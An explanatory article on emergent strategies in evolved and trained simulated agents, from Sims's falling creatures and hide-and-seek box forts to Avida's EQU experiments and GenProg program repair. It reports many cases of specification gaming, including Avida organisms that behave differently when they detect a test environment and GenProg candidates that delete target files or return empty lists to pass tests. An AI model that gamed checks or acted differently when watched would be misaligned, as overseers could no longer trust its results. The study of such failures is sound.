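# Emergent strategies and tool use in evolved and multi-agent simulated agents

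## How agents come to do things nobody programmed

In work from 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground, hoping for clever limbs or a snake-like crawl. His first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 such anecdotes, including Sims's, selected from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. Because the collection was hand-picked, it cannot show how often surprises happen, but it does show that they happen to experienced researchers in many laboratories.

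An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. The agents in these experiments are simulated bodies, self-copying programs or players in a game. Their behaviour develops through either breeding over many generations or training by reward. In both cases, the programmer writes the simulated world and the conditions for success but doesn't specify the behaviour.

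### Breeding, with and without a score

An evolutionary algorithm breeds candidate solutions to a problem. It starts with a population of candidates, usually random, each described by a genome, which is a list of numbers or instructions. A fitness function scores each candidate. The algorithm copies the genomes of the high scorers, makes small random changes to the copies (mutation), sometimes mixes the genomes of two parents, and replaces the old population with the offspring. It then scores the offspring and repeats the process.

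In an example with invented figures, there are five simulated robots. Each robot's genome is a single number, its stride length, and the fitness function is the distance it covers before it falls. Each centimetre of stride adds 0.2 metres to that distance up to a stride of 55 centimetres. Beyond this, the robot grows unsteady and loses 0.4 metres per extra centimetre. The programmer need not know this rule, because it follows from the simulated physics. The algorithm copies the best robot three times and the runner-up twice, then randomly changes each copy's stride by up to 10 centimetres in either direction.

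| Robot | Stride (cm) | Distance (m) | Copies | Offspring's strides (cm) | Offspring's distances (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| B | 35 | 7 | 2 | 43, 32 | 8.6, 6.4 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 3 | 54, 44, 51 | 10.8, 8.8, 10.2 |
| D | 70 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| E | 80 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

In one generation the average distance rises from 5.4 metres to just under 9. The best robot covers 10.8 metres, up from its parent's 10, by taking 54-centimetre strides that nobody programmed. With a genome of thousands of numbers and hundreds of generations, the same loop can produce a gait that nobody had imagined. The score measures only distance, not how the robot moves, so a robot that fell forward and slid would get credit for the slide.

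Lehman and colleagues compare selection by a fitness function to horse breeding, where a person decides which traits to favour. Other systems have no fitness function. Their digital organisms are programs that copy themselves and compete for the memory and processor time they need to do so. A program that copies itself in half as many steps will, other things being equal, leave about twice as many copies in the same processor time, and its descendants will crowd out the rest. Selection comes from survival and reproduction, as in nature. These systems have no specified goal for a result to miss, but they can still produce results the experimenter didn't expect.

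Selection by survival also makes each organism part of the others' environment. Biologists call it coevolution when the success of each population depends on what the others do. A new kind of organism may be a new source of food for a predator or parasite, and some traits help only while they are rare. So a genome that did well a hundred generations ago may do badly now, even though the program's rules have not changed.

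### Learning from reward and from opponents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error within its own lifetime. At each step the agent observes something, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network whose output is a probability for each available action. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

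G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth step is worth 0.729 at the start. Many methods also train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return. The training program makes an action more probable in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it turns out worse. An action that brings no reward itself can therefore become more probable because of a reward that comes much later. The designer specifies which outcomes count but not how the agent should reach them.

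An agent trained on a fixed task eventually has little left to learn. Self-play removes that limit, or at least raises it, by training the agent against current or earlier copies of itself. The method has long been used in board games. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro described in 1995, used it to reach a level competitive with human experts. A copy is a convenient opponent because it is neither far too strong nor far too weak, and it can learn to exploit the agent's mistakes.

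An adapting opponent changes the task even when the rules stay the same. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who always chooses paper averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per round. If the opponent then adapts and plays scissors 80 per cent of the time, with rock and paper at 10 per cent each, always choosing paper averages 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. It has gone from the best policy to the worst, and the best is now to always choose rock, which averages 0.7.

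Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argue that agents can create new challenges for one another simply by adapting. They define a challenge as a change in the value of a policy relative to its alternatives, and a curriculum as a sequence of challenges. Ordinarily a researcher or teacher arranges the curriculum. When the agents produce the sequence themselves, the paper calls it an autocurriculum. It illustrates the idea with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

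Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent with adapting opponents can meet new situations while always doing what currently seems best, because the opponents keep moving it out of the situations it has mastered. In the usual account of reinforcement learning, an agent must sometimes give up a reward to explore. They also separate choosing a strategy from the skill of carrying it out. To block a door, for example, an agent in a physical simulation has to combine many small pushes and turns, and whenever the other side changes strategy, the agent may have to work out new movements.

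Autocurricula can arise from competition, but also within groups where each member gains by taking more from a shared resource and all lose when it runs out. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, some agents learned to punish those who took too much, which changed which behavior earned the most reward for everyone else. This creates another problem, since each member does better by leaving the burden of punishing to others.

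None of this guarantees endless novelty. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, so a population of learners can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely. Agents in more complex games can also cycle if they forget how to beat old opponents, so successful self-play systems usually train against a varied set of earlier policies. In games with few strategies, learning tends to settle near a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Leibo and colleagues listed as an open question whether autocurricula can supply enough variety. Their manifesto draws on biology and earlier experiments but reports no new ones.

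### Emergent strategies, exploits and tools

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) says that definitions of emergence have a common core, which is a higher-level property of a system that comes from interactions among its lower-level parts. It adds that the term is very hard to define exactly because so many fields use it. An emergent strategy, more narrowly, is a behaviour that nobody programmed and that is not directly rewarded, but that arises because it helps the agent under the reward or selection it faces.

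A clear example is the simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, although nothing in the reward was tied to using them. The paper contrasts this with earlier experiments in which the reward explicitly encouraged agents to handle tools. Moving a box can therefore be an emergent strategy in one experiment and a trained skill in another, and telling them apart requires knowing the reward function as well as observing the behavior.

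An exploit is a way to score well that goes against the designer's intention, through a flaw in the score, the simulator or the test. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system for fixing faulty sorting code. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so the evolved "repair" passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Exploits and emergent strategies overlap. Whether a behaviour is emergent depends on the code and the reward. Calling it an exploit is a judgement about what the designer wanted, which designers do not always know precisely until they see the result.

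Open-endedness is the capacity of a system to keep producing new and meaningful forms or behaviours. Researchers dispute its definition, but a system that produces a few surprising behaviours and then stops does not qualify. Baker and colleagues reported as many as six rounds of strategy in their game, but judged that it would probably produce no more without changes.

Debate about what counts as tool use goes back further, and most of it concerns animals. Jane van Lawick-Goodall, who studied wild chimpanzees, defined tool use as using an external object to extend the hand, claw, mouth or beak towards an immediate goal. Benjamin Beck gave a stricter definition in a 1980 book. He required the animal to use an unattached object from its environment to more efficiently alter the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself. The animal must also hold or carry the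 object during use or just before, and be responsible for orienting it effectively. *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023) compares Beck's definition with others. Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck later kept most of his wording but included attached objects that can still be moved, such as a hook on a rope.

Under these conditions, an animal that drops a stone on an egg is using a tool, but one that pounds a fruit against a tree is not, because it never moves the tree. Beck also wanted to exclude rats that press levers in laboratory cages. By the same reasoning, a simulated agent uses a tool when it drags a box into a doorway to keep another agent out, but not when it hides behind a fixed wall. For simulated agents, then, tool use means moving or holding a detached object to change something else.

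Stricter definitions of tool use would exclude even the box. Robert St. Amant and Thomas Horton required either a continuing mechanical interaction between tool and target or a gain or transfer of information, as when a gorilla tests the depth of a pond with a stick. Qin and colleagues note that stacking boxes to reach bananas fails this requirement, since the boxes stay put once stacked. A barricade would seem to fail it too. In *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021) argue that the broad definitions lump together behaviours with little in common. They prefer the narrower concept of "tooling", in which the animal grasps an object and manages its contact with a target while still holding it. Of the 201 forms of tool use they identified in Shumaker's catalogue, 81 qualified. Biologists also haven't settled whether building a nest counts as tool use,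 as Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Impacted Bones*. A fort made of boxes is more like a nest than a hammer. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* quotes Beck's admission that, after 15 years of trying to define tool use, he had "not been totally successful".

Researchers also disagree about whether a tool user has to understand what it is doing. Qin and colleagues read Beck's definition as requiring the user to grasp how the tool is connected to the goal. *Response*, a reply in a dispute over whether dogs that chew sticks are using tools, argues that Beck explicitly kept mental processes out of his definition. Beck's wording favours this behavioural reading because it refers only to how the animal handles the object. On that reading, a simulated agent can count as a tool user without any claim about what it understands.

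### What "unexpected" can mean

Researchers often call emergent behaviour unexpected, but they use the word for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the behaviour does not appear in the code. This is true of nearly everything that evolution or learning produces, including the 54-centimetre stride, and it need not be surprising, since a programmer who sets up a search for a good stride expects to get one.

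A stronger claim is that the designers did not foresee the behaviour. Baker and colleagues, for instance, believed that their game had reached its last stage and then watched two more strategies appear. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectation, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's experience. This makes a claim of surprise hard to check afterwards. People overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, so a reader may find a behaviour obvious even though the experimenter did not expect it.

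Some researchers make surprise part of the test for emergence. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) describes a test that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed in 1999, modelled on the Turing test. A designer describes the local interactions between components in one language, and an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's behaviour in another. The system passes if the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. Hide-and-seek fits this test fairly well, because its design is described in terms of forces, positions and a reward of plus or minus one, while an observer would describe the agents as building forts.

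The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose doubt is discussed in *The Machine as Data* (2015), questioned surprise as a criterion for emergence because the designer's surprise may only reflect a poor analysis of the building blocks and how they combine. *On Complexity and Emergence* adds that surprise wears off once an observer has recognised the new property, although nothing in the system has changed. A definition based on code and reward avoids this problem, since a fort of boxes remains an emergent strategy no matter how often an observer has watched hiders build it.

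Some behaviour that nobody foresaw could have been predicted. Sims's falling creatures are an example. The centre of a tower that topples about its base moves sideways by half the tower's height, so when the score is average speed over a fixed time, a taller tower scores higher. Anyone who had thought to ask could have worked that out on paper. Lehman and colleagues argue that such behaviour can't be foreseen even in principle, appealing to a result in theoretical computer science that the only way to learn the outcome of many programs is to run them. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* goes further and treats the prediction of emergence as a contradiction, since one can only "press play and find out". That seems too strong. The theoretical result rules out a general method that works for every program, but it does not show that a particular simulation, or a particular feature of its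 outcome, is impossible to analyse. The randomness in these experiments does not show this either, because it usually comes from a generator that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and the same code with the same seed will normally repeat the same run.

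## Evolved bodies that exploited simulated physics

Sims's falling towers came from a system that evolved a creature's body together with its controller. Earlier projects had evolved controllers for two-dimensional stick figures whose shape a person had designed. Evolving the shape as well gave the search a far wider choice of ways to move, but it also let a creature score by being tall and falling over.

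### Blocks, joints and small controllers

Each creature consists of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genome is a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node gives the dimensions of a block, the type of joint that attaches it to the rest of the body and how far that joint can bend. Each arrow gives the position, angle and scale of the next block. Several arrows can lead to the same node, so one description of a leg can produce four legs, and a single mutation can lengthen all four. A node with an arrow back to itself produces a chain of blocks, such as a tail.

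The nodes also contain the controller. Sensors in each block measure the angle of its joint, contact with its faces and, in some experiments, the direction of a light. Small processing units add, multiply, compare or store these signals, or generate a steady wave. The outputs set the forces at the joints, up to a limit that depends on the thickness of the blocks. When the program copies a leg, it also copies the leg's part of the controller.

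Sims typically used a population of 300 and kept the best fifth in each generation. The survivors' offspring filled the remaining places, and higher scorers had more offspring. About 40 per cent of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined two parents. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer.

Each population tended to become uniform, but separate runs could produce completely different ways of moving, so Sims ran many and picked out the most successful creatures. In water, some paddled with flippers and others swam like snakes. On land, some crawled like inchworms and others rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presents a selection of these results and links to a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways.

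### Falling, twitching and colliding

A land creature's fitness was its average horizontal speed during ten simulated seconds. When a tower topples, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a 10-metre tower averages 0.5 metres per second and a 20-metre tower averages 1 metre per second, without any muscles. Some creatures also somersaulted after falling, which carried them further.

The simulated physics was sound, since a real tower would fall in much the same way, but the score rewarded creatures for energy they had at the start. Sims therefore let each creature collapse first, running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then measured its speed.

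The swimmers exploited an error in the simulator itself. A simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and Sims's first version used the simple Euler method, which treats the speed and force at the start of a step as constant until the end. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the basic form of this method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²

where f is the number of bounces per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. With a step of 0.01 seconds, one bounce per second adds about 0.4 per cent to the energy at each step. Ten bounces per second add about 39 per cent. These figures are an illustration, not measurements from Sims's program, but they show why speed mattered. Resistance from the water could absorb a small error and not a large one. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the free energy drove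 them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator that Sims described in print used a more accurate method, which estimates the error in each step and adjusts the step's length accordingly.

A third exploit appeared when Sims bred creatures to jump. If a creature struck two of its own parts together at the corners in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw its whole body into the air. Sims patched this too. He concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. He considered this an amusing way to debug a simulator, but not the most practical one.

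### Competing for a cube

Sims also bred creatures to compete in pairs, and there he built the protection against falling into the arena. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, each behind a plane that sloped up and away from it, so that a taller creature had to start further back. They had eight simulated seconds to gain control of the cube. If d₁ and d₂ are the final distances from each creature's nearest point to the cube's centre, the first creature's fitness was

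f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second's was the same with the distances exchanged. A creature one metre from the cube whose opponent is three metres away scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. Keeping the opponent away was therefore worth something in itself. If both were touching the cube, the one that surrounded it more got the better score.

In most runs Sims bred two separate species, and each creature met the best member of the other species from the previous generation. Some creatures pushed their opponent away. Others covered the cube with their bodies, or moved it and followed it. The winner of a later tournament batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other, but it only narrowly beat a one-armed creature that used its light sensors to follow the cube.

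In some runs the lead switched between species many times as one evolved a counter to the other's strategy, while in others one species stayed ahead throughout. Most creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did, so adaptation happened mainly between generations. Sims had no overall measure of progress because each fitness value depended on the opponent. He compared the ways of pairing creatures by how interesting he found the results.

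### Two ways to score a jump

Peter Krcah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, used a different simulator to build on Sims's work. His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), describes an algorithm that protects new designs by dividing the population into species, matches corresponding parts when two creatures mate, and lets bodies grow from a minimal starting structure. The algorithm improved the results on every task he tested. But his attempt to breed jumpers shows that a better search doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

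Krcah first measured fitness for jumping as the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it also produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score nothing.

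Some of the new scores were nearly ten times better, and these came from extremely tall creatures. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, which was the block used for scoring, swung up into the air.

A rough calculation shows what each function rewarded. It assumes that the jumper's and the tower's weight is evenly spread, and that the pole's heavy head puts its centre of gravity 60 centimetres up. The 70-centimetre height is made up to give the tenfold gain.

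| Creature | First score: highest centre of gravity (cm) | Second score: highest point of the original lowest block (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, rises 7 cm | 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 | 7 |
| Motionless tower, 70 cm tall | 35 | 0 |
| Somersaulting pole, 70 cm tall | 60 | up to about 70 |

The pole can score well without turning over completely. Once its head is on the ground, a pole of length L at an angle θ to the floor has its foot at a height of about L sin θ. At 30 degrees, the 70-centimetre pole still scores 35, five times as much as the real jump. Because the score is proportional to L, selection also favours longer poles, just as the first function favoured taller towers.

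Krcah's second function was weak because it followed one block for the whole test. Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of a creature's lowest part. If the program rechecks at every moment which part is lowest, the pole scores nothing while its head rests on the ground.

Krcah's creatures also had oddities that were not exploits, such as a tiny, useless fin on one swimmer's back. Lehman and colleagues trace the fin to a large block that a mutation added early on. The block later got in the way, but Krcah's program had no mutation that could remove a body part, so a series of mutations shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm.

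### Soft robots that shrank

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time step according to the robot's size. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and simulated them in finer steps. Evolution could therefore change the accuracy of the physics by changing the body.

The evolved robots shrank to a few cells, so the simulator used a long time step. Their lowest cells passed into the ground between steps, before the program could detect a collision, and the physics engine pushed them back out at the next step. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots vibrated in this way and drifted quickly across the ground.

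The push supplied energy because such corrections usually act only after a cell has sunk at full speed. Suppose that a cell moves down at one metre per second and that the engine pushes it out like a compressed spring. With a step of a thousandth of a second, the cell can sink up to 1 millimetre before the engine responds, but with a step of a hundredth, it can sink up to 10 millimetres. The energy in a spring grows with the square of its compression, so the deeper cell can receive a hundred times as much. A real spring would have slowed the cell as it sank and then returned only the energy it had absorbed.

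To stop this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Their system also evolved gaits that didn't rely on exploiting the simulator. One robot crawled like an inchworm by contracting opposing groups of muscle cells, and another used stiff, bone-like material to support long legs and moved somewhat like a galloping horse.

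### Walking on elbows and forcing a gripper

Other evolved behaviour surprised researchers without relying on a false source of energy. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could recover from a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. Before any damage occurred, they used a simulator and the MAP-Elites algorithm to collect many different gaits. Once damaged, the robot could try these gaits until it found one that still worked.

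MAP-Elites searches for the best solution of each kind, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm searches for the best overall. The researcher chooses some features of the solutions and divides each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell in a grid. The algorithm repeatedly takes a solution from the grid, changes it at random, and measures the new solution's performance and features. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a solution that performed worse.

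Cully's team used six features, each the fraction of time that one foot touched the ground, and measured performance by speed. A grid with five ranges per feature has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. One cell is for robots whose feet never touch the ground, and the team expected it to stay empty. The algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each test, so the robot's starting position did not count.

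The grid helps explain how such a gait could survive. In a population bred only for speed, a slow elbow-walker would lose to any faster robot, but in MAP-Elites it had to beat only other robots that kept their feet off the ground. The result has something in common with Krcah's pole, because the researchers thought of the empty cell as walking without legs, while the program measured only contact with the feet, and elbows are parts of legs. The two cases differ in purpose, since Cully's team wanted a gait for every pattern of foot contact, and a robot with damaged feet might well need this one.

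In a second case, Ecarlat and colleagues also used MAP-Elites, this time to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The arm could normally grasp the box, and even throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, and expected the arm only to push the box about clumsily. In one evolved movement, the arm pushes the box towards its own base, draws the gripper in close to the base, and sweeps it fast across the table. The impact with the box forces the fingers apart, and they hold the box firmly while the arm carries it elsewhere.

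Lehman and colleagues classify the forced gripper as an exploited flaw in technology and elbow walking as an unexpectedly good solution, but the two categories are hard to separate. The gripper result depends on fingers that give way under force, yet the arm completed more of its assigned task than the researchers had thought possible. A simulated arm that David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved in 1996 to reach targets in mid-air also fits both categories. A bug had disabled its main motor, so it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, and the inertia swung the whole robot round. Evolution took five times as long as before to find this motion.

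Elbow walking is not tool use, because the robot handles no detached object. The gripper comes closer, because the box briefly acts as a wedge that opens the fingers, and Beck's definition allows a tool to alter the condition of its user. But the box is also the object the arm is supposed to move. If tool use requires moving or holding one object to change something else, neither the forced grasp nor a Sims creature batting away the cube it is competing for counts as tool use.

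### Newer simulators

Researchers still design bodies and controllers together, but many now combine evolution with neural network training. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025), Luke Strgar and Sam Kriegman trained a single controller on many different simulated bodies before evolving new ones. Evolution could then add, remove or recombine body parts and test the result immediately, without training a controller for each design. When they trained the shared controller and evolved the bodies at the same time, the population converged on similar bodies that were easy for that controller to steer, which they call diversity collapse. Unlike exploits of simulated physics, this shortcut arises from the training procedure and doesn't require an error in the physics.

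Physical exploits are still possible because simulators still advance in finite steps and approximate contact between bodies. Widely used engines can be exploited too. During development of the 2005 video game *NERO*, which ran on a commercial engine, robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up walls, and in 2019 the seekers in hide-and-seek learned to "surf" on boxes. It is hard to tell how common such exploits are in current work, because researchers tend to fix a bug and report the experiment that follows. Researchers can check a finished design by running it again with a much shorter time step. Energy gained from integration error or from sinking into the ground should shrink with the step, while a gait that doesn't depend on these errors should keep roughly the same speed.

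## Avida and the programs that evolved to beat a test

The digital organisms in Avida are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. They have no bodies and no simulated physics to exploit. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created the platform at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. It descends from Tierra, an earlier system of self-copying programs that Adami, in *Digital Evolution*, calls a proof of concept. His group added a reward of extra processor time for organisms that perform a calculation correctly, which lets them copy themselves sooner.

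Researchers have used these rewards to study how complex abilities can evolve. In a separate experiment, Ofria tried to stop organisms from getting faster by removing every mutant that did, but they got faster anyway.

### How an organism earns processor time

An Avida genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Each organism has its own virtual processor, which runs the instructions in order unless one of them sends it to another position. Some instructions copy the genome, one instruction at a time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues describe the best-known Avida experiment in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). Each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one, and each copied genome had a 5 per cent chance of losing an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of gaining one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, so it averaged 50 ×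 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per copy.

The organisms lived on a grid with room for 3,600. Each new copy replaced the organism in a randomly chosen cell, either its parent's or one of the eight neighbouring it, so organisms that copied themselves faster displaced slower ones.

To earn extra processor time, an organism had to read strings of 32 binary digits and output the correct result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 instructions, "nand", is a logic operation. It compares two strings digit by digit and returns 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. All the other functions have to be built from it. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU ("equals"), which returns 1 where two strings match and 0 where they differ. It takes at least five nand operations. Here is one way to do it, with strings of four digits, A = 1100 and B = 1010:

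| Step | Operation | Result | Function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 0111 | NAND | ×2 |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N (B, or the opposite of A) | ×4 |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N, with the inputs exchanged | none if already earned |
| 4 | Step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR (the digits differ) | ×16 |
| 5 | Step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU | ×32 |

Every intermediate result on this route is a function that also earned a reward if the organism output it. An organism could earn each reward only once in its life, and only if all 32 digits were right. The rewards multiplied, so an organism that performed all nine functions got 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

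### Stepping stones to EQU

Lenski and colleagues filled each population with identical copies of an ancestor that could copy itself but couldn't calculate anything. Populations under the same rewards differed only in their random seed. Each population ran for the equivalent of almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
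|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once under every set. So no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. But when none of the simpler functions was rewarded, EQU never appeared, even though those populations tried more genomes, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. Fifty failures don't prove that it was impossible, because if the true success rate were 5 per cent, about one in 13 sets of 50 runs would contain no successes. But fifty failures do rule out a success rate close to 46 per cent.

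The rewards for simpler functions mattered because they kept useful parts in the population. A mutation that completes NAND doubles an organism's processor time, so its descendants multiply, and any of them can acquire the next part. Without the reward, NAND gives no advantage, and selection doesn't remove later mutations that break it. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The mutation that produced EQU changed a single instruction.

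A critic could object that the researchers biased the experiment by choosing a difficult function with useful functions on the way to it. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate functions, and that their control shows what happens without them. The reply is fair, but the experiment shows only that selection can build a complex function from useful parts, not how often such parts are available in nature.

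EQU was directly rewarded, so it isn't an emergent strategy in the sense used here. Step counting, which evolved in a later Avida experiment, comes closer. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* calls it "initially a complete surprise", because the researchers had not designed a problem that required measuring distance.

### Harmful mutations and chance

Avida can record every mutation, so the researchers could trace the line of descent from the ancestor to the first organism that performed EQU. In the population they studied most closely, this line had 111 steps in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by about 3 per cent or less, and may have survived only because a helpful mutation soon followed.

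Two of these mutations cut fitness by more than half. One of the two, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. To find out whether this was luck, Lenski and colleagues reversed the step 110 mutation in the EQU organism. EQU disappeared, which showed that in that genome the mutation that had destroyed NAND was also necessary for EQU.

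Across the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five cases, and in three of those, EQU depended on it. The check covered only the last step before EQU, so it could have missed harmful mutations that mattered earlier. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues prevented harmful mutations in some Avida populations and left others unrestricted. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements that were otherwise out of reach. In a post about the work, Covert writes that it is impossible to predict which harmful mutation will lead to such an improvement.

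Chance also affected how many steps it took to evolve EQU. In principle, 16 well-placed mutations could have turned the ancestor into an organism that performed EQU, but the actual lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps. Under the original conditions, even whether a population evolved EQU in the time allowed depended on chance. But Discover (2005) reported that when Ofria repeated the experiment with a limited supply of input numbers, every population evolved EQU and took about a fifth as long. He suspected that scarcity had allowed several kinds of organism to coexist, which gave evolution more opportunities to succeed.

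### Ofria's attempt to stop organisms getting faster

Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They can adapt by copying themselves faster, or by becoming more robust, so that the average mutation does less damage. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block any gain in speed. After each mutation, the system paused the run and timed how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

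Lehman and colleagues report that replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise, which confused Ofria. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Because the test registered no replication, the system let these organisms into the main population, where they performed the rewarded tasks and copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

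Lehman and colleagues don't trace the mutations involved, but the behavior could plausibly have evolved without foresight. Suppose a mutation makes one particular input number halt copying. With random 32-digit inputs, that number would almost never turn up in the main population, so the mutation would have almost no effect there. But if the test uses that number, later mutations can speed up copying on every other input without the test detecting them. The test might even have preserved the halt. If the system measured parent and mutant in the same test, the parent would have scored zero, so any mutant that lost the halt would have looked faster and been eliminated.

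Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now used the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time and so has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test.

To see why that is enough, suppose that 100 such mutants can halve their copying time by performing the task. In the test, about 50 perform it and the system eliminates them. The other 50 happen not to perform it, so they look no faster than their parents and return to the main population. There, they and their descendants perform the task in half of their lives. The system tests only new mutants, so descendants with no further mutations are never tested. The table compares the 50 survivors and their descendants with 100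 ordinary organisms that split in two once per generation, assuming unlimited room and no more mutations.

| Ordinary generations elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary organisms | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Test survivors and their descendants | 50 | 125 | 325 | 850 | 2,225 |

The mutants lose half their number once, then gain in every generation. By the third they are ahead.

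Ofria finally replaced the separate test with a system that tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain by being slow in the test and fast outside it, because the system measured speed where it affected the number of offspring. Performing a task only occasionally didn't help either, since the system could eliminate an organism whenever the gain appeared.

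The account doesn't include replication rates or the number of runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Discover described the same test in 2005, before the 2018 collection was published.

### Repairs that passed without repairing

GenProg is a program-repair system that evolves changes to faulty software. Its fitness function is the number of tests that a changed program passes. One changed program passed its sorting tests by returning an empty list. The tests, which came from researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs, checked the order of the output but not whether it still contained the original numbers. Counting the items would have been enough to reject the empty list.

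In other experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect solutions suddenly appeared, although the programs were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. Every other candidate then got full marks too, so the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over the rest, and the exploit needed only one accident rather than a long history of selection.

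In a third project, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, to stop runaway calculations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. In all these cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

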